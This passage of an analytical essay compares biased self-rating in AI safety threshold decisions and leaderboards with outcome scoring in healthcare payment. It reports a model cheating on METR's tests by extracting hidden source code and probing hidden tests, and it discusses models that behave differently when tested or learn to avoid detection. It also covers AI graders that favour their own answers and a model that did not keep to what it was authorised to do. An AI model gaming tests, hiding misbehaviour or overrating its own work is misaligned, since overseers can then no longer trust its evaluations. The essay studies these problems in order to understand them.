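Anthropic does not report going back to the 11 people whose answers favoured release, and METR described the follow-up as selective. Checking only one kind of answer can bias a count even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose 4 of 16 people believe that a model qualifies and 12 do not, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. The first count is 6 in favour. If the company questions only those 6, it finds the 3 who made a mistake and lowers the count to 3. It misses the believer who ticked "unlikely" by mistake, so the final count is below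 the true 4. A nurse who repeats only the blood pressure readings that miss a target biases the results in the same way.

METR also saw the questionnaire, which is not public, and found other features that could have encouraged low ratings:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at 0.1% had to tick the same box.
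- The survey opened by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the higher safety level in or out.
- The most important question appeared under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

METR considered the lack of finer answers a significant problem and the wording a minor one. It also doubted that staff could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, because its own experiments with software developers had shown how hard this is.

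The small sample also adds uncertainty. Even if all 16 people had said no immediately, and Anthropic had picked them at random from its technical staff, up to about 17% of the staff could have disagreed (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Even if all the staff agreed, they could be wrong.

The result also depends on who takes part. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited most of the assessors from the 30 staff who used its coding tool most. For Opus 4.6, it included people from a wider range of jobs, because heavy users might have work that is unusually easy to automate. The average estimated productivity gain fell from 220% to 152%, although Opus 4.6 was better in most respects. The median stayed at 100%. Anthropic acknowledged that people with less experience of a model may also know less about what it can do, so it is unclear which sample's estimates were more accurate.

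METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied largely on its own tests and on months of public use, during which it saw no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also thought the release was justified, but he thought the system for deciding had broken down, though other companies' systems were worse.

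METR's agreement makes a gross error in this case less likely, but it is not an independent second rating. METR knew Anthropic's answer when it formed its own, and much of the evidence METR used appeared only after the release. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review, though it requested no redactions and METR published its criticisms.

### Who signs off, and what a low rating saves

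Three of Anthropic's teams tested Opus 4.6 for dangerous abilities and reported their findings. Another team, Alignment Stress Testing, independently reviewed and criticised the report. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive then made the decision. Anthropic also consulted outside experts, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a week to test the model for biological risks.

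The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the staff who assess a model from those who develop it. This should help, since people who have spent months building a model may struggle to judge it. But both groups have the same employer, like the doctors and clinical coders in a hospital, and the chief executive who approves the safety decision is also responsible for the company's income.

A developer's motive to give a low rating depends on what a high rating would require of it. If a model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the policy then in force would have required a level of security that Anthropic already had in place. It would also have required a written case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing harmful goals and explained how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level.

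Anthropic decided to write such a report for Opus 4.6 anyway. It had promised one for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its compliance would not depend on a difficult and subjective judgement. Because the report was due whatever the answer, Anthropic lost much of the advantage of answering "not reached", and a deliberately biased answer is less likely here than the survey's weaknesses might suggest. Anthropic could still benefit from that answer in other ways, for example by avoiding the publicity of announcing that a model could replace its researchers.

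### Later models and the R&D Automation Index

Once a developer has approved one model, it can approve others by comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded in May that the model did not advance capabilities beyond the company's most capable existing model. In July, Anthropic said Claude Opus 5 was comparable at AI research to an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. It judged that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers and did not cross the threshold.

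Such comparisons take little effort, and they make sense if the earlier judgement was sound. But if Anthropic rated the first model too low, it can repeat the error with every model it compares to that one. A series of small improvements can also take models past a threshold without any single step looking important. Anthropic gave a similar warning about one of its biology tests, so it did not treat the test as strong evidence that a model was below the higher threshold.

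Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside AI companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, according to its R&D Automation Index. Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings.

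The index covers far more work than a survey of 16 people could. But a Claude model rates work that Claude took part in, and it has to decide what counts as leading. Rilke and Sliwka's AI rater was too generous to job applications even with no bonus at stake. If the rater in Anthropic's index was too generous to the same degree in February and August, both figures would be too high, but the rise between them would still be informative. If a change of model or instructions made the rater more generous over time, some of the rise would come from the change in rating.

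It is also unclear whether Anthropic would prefer a high or a low share. A high share makes the model look valuable to customers but also suggests the company is approaching its own threshold. The 26% figure is consistent with the July judgement on Opus 5, because a model can lead a quarter of the work under supervision and still be unable to replace a researcher.

### Significant help with weapons, but below the higher threshold

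Anthropic's decisions about biological weapons risks depend just as much on judgement. Opus 4.6's test results were mixed. In one trial, 20 biologists with doctorates designed new biological workflows, and those with access to the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. The model also passed the lower threshold on all six computational biology tasks for the first time. But the experts did not broadly judge any of the biologists' plans to be highly creative or likely to succeed, and the virology protocols still had too many critical failures to work.

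Anthropic concluded that the model was below its higher weapons threshold but said this was less clear than it would like. One difficulty was that, partly because of restrictions on information, it had only a limited understanding of who might carry out an attack and what abilities they would need.

In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached "CB-1", which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2", which concerns new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes this in its summary as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". According to the same summary, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

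The two statements are compatible if the model mainly helps such attackers with weapons that already exist. But the decision then depends heavily on how the company describes the danger. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the higher threshold covered substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. The policy text that METR quotes includes both designing new weapons and greatly speeding up existing work as examples of such help. A finding of significant help to well-resourced attackers seems closer to that description than to one about new weapons. Anthropic may have had good reasons to focus on new weapons, which could be harder to defend against, but the change of wording makes it difficult to compare the 2026 judgement with earlier ones.

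Anthropic gave critics evidence to use against it by publishing its doubts, which a company trying to hide the risk would be unlikely to do. But the admission is not evidence that the final answer was unbiased, because a developer can describe the uncertainty honestly and still consistently resolve it in favour of the answer that costs it less.

### Decisions that cost the developer money

Developers do sometimes choose the more burdensome rating. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. It was the first model OpenAI had launched under this rating.

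In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach "Critical", the top level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. On 1 September, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. It began a limited release two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would restrict the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

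Later that month, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's public release, which was planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions count against the idea that a developer will always find a way to declare its model safe. The precautionary rating of GPT-5.3-Codex is especially useful evidence because the developer decided a doubtful case against its own commercial interest, whereas the theory of cut-offs predicts that developers will tilt such ratings in their own favour.

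The decisions on Astra and GPT-6.1 are harder to interpret. Even a strongly biased developer would report a danger that was too obvious to deny or that outsiders were likely to discover. Customers also learn from a "Critical" rating that a model is exceptionally good at cybersecurity, which may help the developer recover some of the cost of restricting it. Shelving GPT-6.1 brought no such benefit, but the problem there was the model's behaviour, not whether its abilities had reached a threshold.

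A few decisions that cost developers money also can't show how often developers bias their other decisions in their own favour. Measuring that would require a list of close cases, including those a company never announced, and a second decision on each from people with nothing to gain.

### The same rating with a smaller consequence

A developer that finds a gate too restrictive can change what happens when a model reaches the threshold, without changing the rating. In December 2025, METR compared twelve company policies and found conditions for halting development in eight and for halting deployment in nine, with Anthropic's policy including both.

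Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, the same month it released Opus 4.6. The new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic might therefore continue development in cases where, given the same test results and hazard rating, it had previously promised to stop.

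A serious argument for the change is that if one company pauses while equally advanced competitors continue, the world may be no safer, and the company loses its influence over how others develop AI. But the new condition also requires Anthropic to judge whether its own lead is significant, and Anthropic has a stake in the answer because it can keep working if it concludes that its lead is small.

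Weaker consequences could also lead developers to rate their models more honestly, as Prendergast and Topel's model implies. A developer that no longer has to stop when a model reaches a threshold has less reason to deny that the model has reached it. If companies rate more models as dangerous, it might therefore be because models have become more dangerous, because companies have become more candid, or because the rating now has weaker consequences for them.

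## When outsiders score the same AI system again

An outside tester can score the same AI model again, whereas the patients in MedPAC's comparison might have changed between ratings. If the two scores differ, a change in the model cannot be the reason. The developer may have been biased, but chance, the scoring rules, the software around the model and the choice of grader can also affect a score. Most of the evidence below comes from performance tests, on which developers gain from a high score, rather than tests of dangerous abilities.

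### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. LMArena, which runs the site, uses a statistical model to turn the votes into a score for each AI model. An AI model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

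In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million LMArena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that LMArena let some developers test several unreleased variants of a model under code names and then publish only the score they preferred. This selects results in the same way as a service that completes discharge forms only for patients who did well.

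To count the variants, the researchers collected contests between January and March 2025 and prompted the unnamed models to say who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. They found another 16 Meta variants on a separate leaderboard for tasks with images. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, and it ranked second.

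These counts are approximate because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. For example, some of LMArena's own test systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. The researchers corrected the errors they noticed but may have missed others, as well as variants that rarely appeared.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI developer that competes on the leaderboard, which let them run a small trial. In March 2025 they entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

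The scores of the two identical copies are a true repeat rating, by voters who had no reason to favour either copy. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains a gap of 17. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes the same point in the site's defence. But a developer that can see both scores and publish the higher one benefits from this random variation.

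### The best of ten equal models

Suppose a developer tests ten variants that all have a true score of 1,200. Singh and colleagues calculate that after 3,000 votes, the random error in a score has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. A variant entered alone will score 1,200 on average, but the highest of the ten scores will average about 1,210, because the highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that at least one variant scores above 1,200 is 1,023 in 1,024.

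Every vote in this example is honest and LMArena calculates every score correctly, yet the published score is almost certain to be too high.

Real variants usually have different true scores because developers train them in slightly different ways. The table compares variants with equal true scores to variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an invented but plausible figure. Each variant receives 3,000 votes.

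| Variants tested | Average gain if all are equal (all luck) | Average gain if they differ | Part of that gain due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 4 |

When the variants differ, the developer gains much more from choosing among them, but most of that gain is real because voters do prefer the chosen variant to the others.

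### What the operators dispute

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing, but their figures conflict. A summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. LMArena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores would vary. In its own analysis, it found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table for equal variants.

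*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note criticising the same simulation, explains most of the disagreement. It distinguishes choosing a better model from choosing a lucky score, and argues that part of a leaderboard's job is to help developers find their best model. LMArena's 11-point estimate measures only luck, whereas the larger estimates also include real differences between variants.

A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27. The 38-point gap between Cohere's two different variants is consistent with that, but one pair is far too little evidence to establish it.

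LMArena also argued that the lucky part of a score disappears as new visitors vote. It does eventually, but more slowly if the original votes still count. In the example with ten equal variants, another 3,000 votes would cut the bonus from 10 points to 5. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. That rule would not cover a developer that tested exactly ten, as in the example.

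The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test this way. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Large companies also make more models, so unequal numbers do not prove unequal treatment. But whatever the reason for the difference, a developer that enters one model is at a disadvantage against one that enters 27.

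Even a real gain on the leaderboard may not make a model better in general. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on the same amount of data, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Chatbot Arena. They compared each copy with a rival model on 500 questions from the site. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On a general knowledge test, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so training on Arena data had not helped there. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this shift of effort towards the measured task. LMArena pointed out that an AI model, not human voters, had judged the answers to the 500 questions, so the experiment doesn't show how far the copies would have risen on the leaderboard.

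### One model, three time horizons

Repeated tests can also give different results because of a scoring rule that nobody chose for their own benefit. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and tried to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time.

METR often detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, more often than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

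METR calculated the result under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same answers from the same model. The upper limit for the middle estimate is more than five years of full-time work.

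Suppose a test has ten very long tasks, and the model solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves out the attempts that involved cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so it could be shorter than these tasks, equal to them or longer, depending on how the tester counts cheating. Few tests contain many tasks this long, so a handful of disputed attempts can determine the time horizon.

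Each rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheated is defensible but has a weakness. Counting them as failures avoids rewarding cheating, but the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding them, though seemingly neutral, makes the model look more capable if it cheats mainly when it is stuck, because this removes its likely failures. A clinic's results can be skewed in the same way when it has no final scores for patients who dropped out.

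METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. If a release policy had set a limit of 50 hours, the model would have passed under METR's standard scoring rule and failed under the other two. A developer with a stake in the result could choose among the three rules without recording anything false. METR reduced this risk by following its standard rule and publishing the other two results as well.

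METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on OpenAI's own results from other tests, which the company had shared with it.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post about its evaluation. METR said the review was meant to protect confidential information and had not led it to change any conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The evaluation is closer to an independent measure than a developer's own rating, but a less favourable conclusion might have been harder to publish.

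### One model, with and without its memory

The scaffold around a model, also called a harness, can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Players score better by using fewer actions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, designed it to compare AI systems with people.

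ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for Astra with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features the developer built for its own model. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so they fit within the model's limits.

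Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
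| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Each of the two headline figures is the best of six runs at different levels of effort. Choosing the best run makes little difference for the Provider Adapter, whose six runs average 98.3%, but a large difference for the Standard harness, whose scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined why the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, the score on the public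 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI ran this comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support the general claim that these settings matter. OpenAI also argues convincingly that testing the models without these features may underestimate what they do in practice, because its customers use them with the features on.

ARC Prize defends both approaches because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the tools its developer designed for it. Neither result is wrong, but comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading.

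When Astra came out, OpenAI's launch announcement cited its 99.9% score, and many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained that the older model's score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledged that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, an improvement of about 55 points rather than 92, so about 40% of the apparent progress came from the change of harness.

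A developer that wanted a low rating on a hazard test could use the harness that discards the model's reasoning and defend it as the standard one. An outside tester who wants to know how dangerous a model might be should therefore give more weight to the run that keeps the reasoning, even if the run that discards it is fairer for ranking companies.

### AI graders and their own answers

Many tests ask for essays, advice or long pieces of work that a simple computer program cannot mark right or wrong. Testers increasingly use another AI model to mark them. If that model favours its own answers, an outsider who repeats the test with the same grader will repeat the bias.

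A model that gives itself high marks may simply have written better answers, or may mark everyone generously. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated these possibilities by using human raters as a reference. Nine AI models each answered 596 requests, which produced 5,364 answers. Three trained people rated every answer, and the same nine models marked them too. The researchers then estimated each AI grader's score in roughly this way:

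AI grader's score = general generosity + sensitivity × human score + bonus for its own answers

In one illustration, an AI grader gives 0.40 to another model's answer that people rated 0.50. It gives 0.65 to its own answer, which people also rated 0.50, so its bonus to itself is 0.25. The full calculation also accounts for any bonus the grader gives to models from the same company's family.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no such tendency, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The human ratings were an imperfect reference, because agreement between raters was only modest after correction for chance. *UDA* (2025) also found that some AI graders overrated their own answers relative to other graders, while some underrated them.

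More precise marking instructions do not reliably solve the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave 12 AI graders lists of specific requirements and asked whether each answer met them. For programming tasks, the researchers could check every requirement by running the code. They measured how often a grader passed an answer on a requirement it had actually failed. They divided this rate for the grader's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

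| AI grader | Programming tasks | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 1.12 |

A large ratio can come from a fairly small number of errors. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, yet its programming verdicts were 97% accurate overall. A grader that wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures would also have a ratio of 20.

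In the medical conversations, GPT-5 overestimated its own performance by about 4 points, which could change the ranking of closely matched models. Pombal and colleagues had no answers known to be correct for these conversations, so they used the majority vote of five AI graders as the reference. Four of the five graders in the table were on that panel and could pull the reference towards their own opinions. The researchers note that this tends to hide favouritism.

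A grader may also pass its own wrong answer without favouring itself, because the misunderstanding that led to the answer may stop it from detecting the mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating four earlier studies with an extra comparison. When a grader had answered a question badly, they replaced its answer with an equally bad one from another model and had it judge again. If the question's difficulty were the only cause, the grader should be just as likely to prefer the other model's bad answer.

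Only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant. On a reading test, one Qwen model gave its own wrong answers a 30% chance of winning, 6.5 percentage points lower than it gave wrong answers by others. Some favouritism remained. On a test of general helpfulness, Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers a 43.5% chance of winning, 22.9 points higher than it gave inferior answers by others.

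Roytburg and colleagues tested mostly older models that compared two answers side by side, so their result does not overturn the newer findings on lists of requirements. Pombal and colleagues report that favouritism remained after they accounted for question difficulty and grader quality. Together, the studies show that some AI graders favour themselves on some tasks, but you can't infer from them whether a particular grader does, or by how much.

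A developer that chooses its own model as the grader may benefit from this bias, knowingly or not. The bias could also affect Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which relies on Claude models' ratings.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. It might avoid harmful actions that it would take in ordinary use, or score below its ability on a test of dangerous skills. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. This does not establish that the model changed its behaviour, but a model that can identify a test could behave differently during it.

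A model that changes its behaviour when tested causes a different problem from a biased rater. A biased rater records the true performance wrongly, so an honest second rater can expose the error. If the model changes its behaviour, an honest rater correctly records a performance that is not typical, and a second rater who runs a similar test will probably see the same performance and agree. Similarly, Gujarat's surprise re-checks could catch a factory that ran its filters only on audit days, but another visit arranged in advance could not.

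Good behaviour in a test can therefore be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to hide misbehaviour were fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer of these faults, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought ordinary pre-release tests could not settle whether it had, because outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

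## Ways of protecting a score that carries money or permission

One way to keep people from distorting a score for money is to stop basing payment on it, but other payment rules create incentives too. A clinic paid for each visit gains from extra visits whether or not they help, and a clinic with a fixed budget gains by doing less. If hazard tests had no effect on the release of AI models, developers would have little reason to skew them, but the tests would not keep a dangerous model off the market either.

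In *Measures That Matter*, Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, argues that mental health services should be paid for outcomes even though they can game the figures. He thinks patients who get care often get poor care, partly because so few clinicians measure whether it works. He cites a review in which fewer than 20% of behavioural health providers used any objective measure of progress, and a randomised trial in which patients with depression recovered sooner when regular measurements guided their treatment. He sees tying payment to outcomes as the next and hardest step, but says that paying for visits regardless of results "virtually guarantees mediocrity".

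His evidence supports measuring outcomes more than paying for them, because the trial used scores to guide treatment and did not test payment. But he is right to compare paying for outcomes with what funders would otherwise do. When Medicare paid nursing facilities by the minute of therapy, the facilities gave far more therapy, with little sign that patients needed it.

A funder can also tie only part of the money to results. *Outcomes-based payment for mental healthcare*, English guidance from 2015, combined a fixed core payment with one that depended on outcomes, and suggested phasing in the second once services could supply the data. In Prendergast and Topel's model, cutting the reward per point by nine tenths cuts the bias by nine tenths, but it weakens the reward for better care just as much. Other safeguards are meant to make a false improvement harder to achieve than a real one.

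### Audits and penalties

MedPAC suggested that Medicare search providers' function scores for unusual patterns, such as large improvements that patients' age or illnesses can't explain, or discharge ratings that are often two or more levels above the next provider's admission ratings. Contractors would then visit those providers and examine a sample of records, and Medicare could fine providers for inaccurate or poorly documented scores.

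Checking the records is a limited safeguard because the staff who gave the score usually also wrote the notes. MedPAC also described a stronger check, in which an independent assessor and the provider's staff rate the same patient at the same time. The patient cannot change between the two ratings, but staff who know an assessor is watching may score more carefully than usual.

Fines also have to be very large to deter a provider that cares only about money:

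smallest fine that deters = gain ÷ (chance of an audit × chance of proving the error)

In Australia, a hospital earns about A$6,240 more if a voluntary patient's weighted score is 9 instead of 8. If auditors checked 2% of ratings and could prove half of the errors they examined, the fine for one wrong rating would have to be A$624,000 to cancel out the expected gain. A funder could hardly charge that much for a difference on which honest clinicians disagree. Smaller fines would deter many clinicians, because most dislike recording false scores. But a clinician who resolved a doubtful item in the hospital's favour may not think of the score as false.

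Auditors can detect a hospital's average bias more easily than they can prove a single error. Suppose the difference between two honest raters' HoNOS totals for the same patient has a standard deviation of 4 points. By having about 125 patients rated a second time, an auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a hospital that scores one point too high on average. The auditor could not tell which ratings were wrong, but the funder could reduce the hospital's payments to correct for the average bias. This would work poorly for small wards, which might not treat 125 suitable patients in a year.

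### Letting someone else give the first score

Medicare could also stop letting the provider that gains from the first score assign it. Under another of MedPAC's options, a home health agency would have to accept the score that a rehabilitation hospital gave a new patient at discharge. If the agency disagreed, the two would have to agree on a score or ask an outside reviewer.

This protection relies on the two providers' opposing interests in the score. An agency that received too little for patients with inflated scores would have reason to complain. It could also refuse those patients without saying why. If one company owned both providers, it could choose whichever score earned it more overall.

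Disputes could be very common. On the forms MedPAC used for its main comparison, the second provider gave a lower rating in about 246,000 of 376,000 pairs in 2017. If providers had contested a quarter of these, reviewers would have had more than 60,000 cases to settle. MedPAC warned that outside review would take a lot of resources.

The hospital that treated the patient before post-acute care could supply the score instead. It would often have no stake in the later payment, and Medicare could compare its rating with the next provider's. But MedPAC pointed out that most post-acute stays do not follow a hospital stay, and the extra assessments would raise hospitals' costs. Some hospitals also run their own rehabilitation units or nursing facilities, so they would gain by understating the abilities of patients they transfer there.

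### Asking the patient, or using hospital records

Patients could rate themselves, so that providers would no longer supply the answers. When MedPAC considered this in 2019, no post-acute quality programme used patients' own reports. Many post-acute patients are very ill or have cognitive impairments, so relatives or others would have to answer for some of them.

MedPAC cited a study in which most rehabilitation patients with neurological disorders used a tablet to answer questions and were willing to answer again a month after leaving. But many patients would probably have needed help, and the researchers had to send several reminders and interview some people by telephone. Ward staff who give that help can influence the answers, but if nobody helps, the patients in the worst state are the most likely to be missing from the results.

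The timing of a questionnaire can also change the result. Insel describes research that compared people's answers to the PHQ-9, the depression questionnaire, with their daily mood ratings over the same two weeks. The two matched only loosely, and the PHQ-9 score depended mostly on the peak rating and the most recent one. A clinic could therefore improve its results by sending the questionnaire on a good day, without influencing how anyone answers.

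Medicare has also used patients' reports to compare private insurance plans. It surveys a random sample of each plan's members, then surveys the same people two years later. The plans do not pick the sample, but MedPAC noted that the survey often found no significant differences between plans. A measure that is hard to manipulate can still give a funder too little information to justify paying one organisation more than another.

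Hospital admissions have a similar limitation, because they depend on much besides how well patients function. If a home health agency's bonus depended on admissions, the agency might earn nothing for improving patients' ability to bathe.

### Leaving the score out of the payment

MedPAC's most general safeguard was to adjust payments for differences between patients without using anything the provider controls. It followed this principle in its design for a single payment system covering all four kinds of post-acute care, which set payments using age, diagnoses and other records but left out ratings of function.

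In *Evaluating Potential Proxies for Patient Functional Status* (2023), Garrett, Wissoker and Skopec of the Urban Institute, a policy research organisation, examined how this would affect providers' incentives. They used records of about 2.9 million stays in 2017 to calculate the ratio of payments to costs for patients at five levels of function. A ratio of 1.10 means that Medicare would pay 10% more than the cost of care.

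| Patient's level of function | Function left out | Function included | Function replaced by other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Low | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Medium | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| High | 1.36 | 1.10 | 1.31 |
| Very high | 1.35 | 1.10 | 1.31 |

Without function scores, providers would earn about 35% above cost on the most independent patients and only 2% or 3% on those who needed the most help. They would no longer gain by misreporting function, but they would have a financial reason to turn dependent patients away.

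The last column shows one of the most successful attempts to find a substitute. Garrett and colleagues added about 500 detailed diagnosis groups, combinations of characteristics selected by an algorithm, and a prediction of whether each patient had high function. These additions barely narrowed the gap, because diagnoses are weak predictors of how well a person can walk or eat. The original records explained 16% of the variation in function scores, and adding the diagnosis groups and combinations raised this to only 21%.

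Claims for wheelchairs, home hospital beds and oxygen might predict function better, and earlier studies had found that they were related to disability. The researchers left these claims out because patients mainly use the equipment at home, often after the care is over, and because providers could order more of it if that raised their payments.

The calculations rely on the same function scores that MedPAC distrusted, and only 61% of stays had a matching assessment. If providers recorded some fairly independent patients as dependent, the truly dependent ones probably cost more than the table shows, and payments that ignore function would fall even further short for them. Extra payments for very expensive stays would narrow the gap somewhat, but the ratio would still be at least 1.25 for the two most independent groups.

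Garrett and colleagues concluded that policymakers would have to accept either possible gaming of function scores or large differences in how profitable patients are. Gaming mainly costs the funder and honest competitors money, while providers may refuse unprofitable patients and leave them without suitable care. A reasonable compromise might be to give function some weight in payment, but less than its relation to cost would justify, which would reduce both problems but remove neither.

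### Paying for work that a third party can check

A funder can avoid outcome scores by paying for treatment that is known to help, but it still needs to know that the treatment took place. Garner, Lwin and colleagues (2018), in *Pay-for-performance as a cost-effective implementation strategy*, describe an unusually thorough way of checking, which researchers used in the randomised trial of payments for delivering the Adolescent Community Reinforcement Approach. The trial covered 29 American organisations, 105 therapists and 1,173 young patients. Therapists in 14 of the organisations could earn two bonuses:

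- **$50 for each month of competent work.** Therapists had to record at least 80% of their face-to-face sessions. A trained rater listened to one recording, chosen at random, and checked whether the therapist had delivered every part of at least one procedure competently.
- **$200 for each patient who received the intended treatment.** This meant at least 10 of 12 procedures, over at least seven sessions, in the first 14 weeks. The rater checked this from the recordings too.

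A second rater, who did not know which therapists could earn bonuses, agreed with the first 95% of the time. The research team ran the checks and paid the bonuses, so neither the therapists nor their employers controlled the result.

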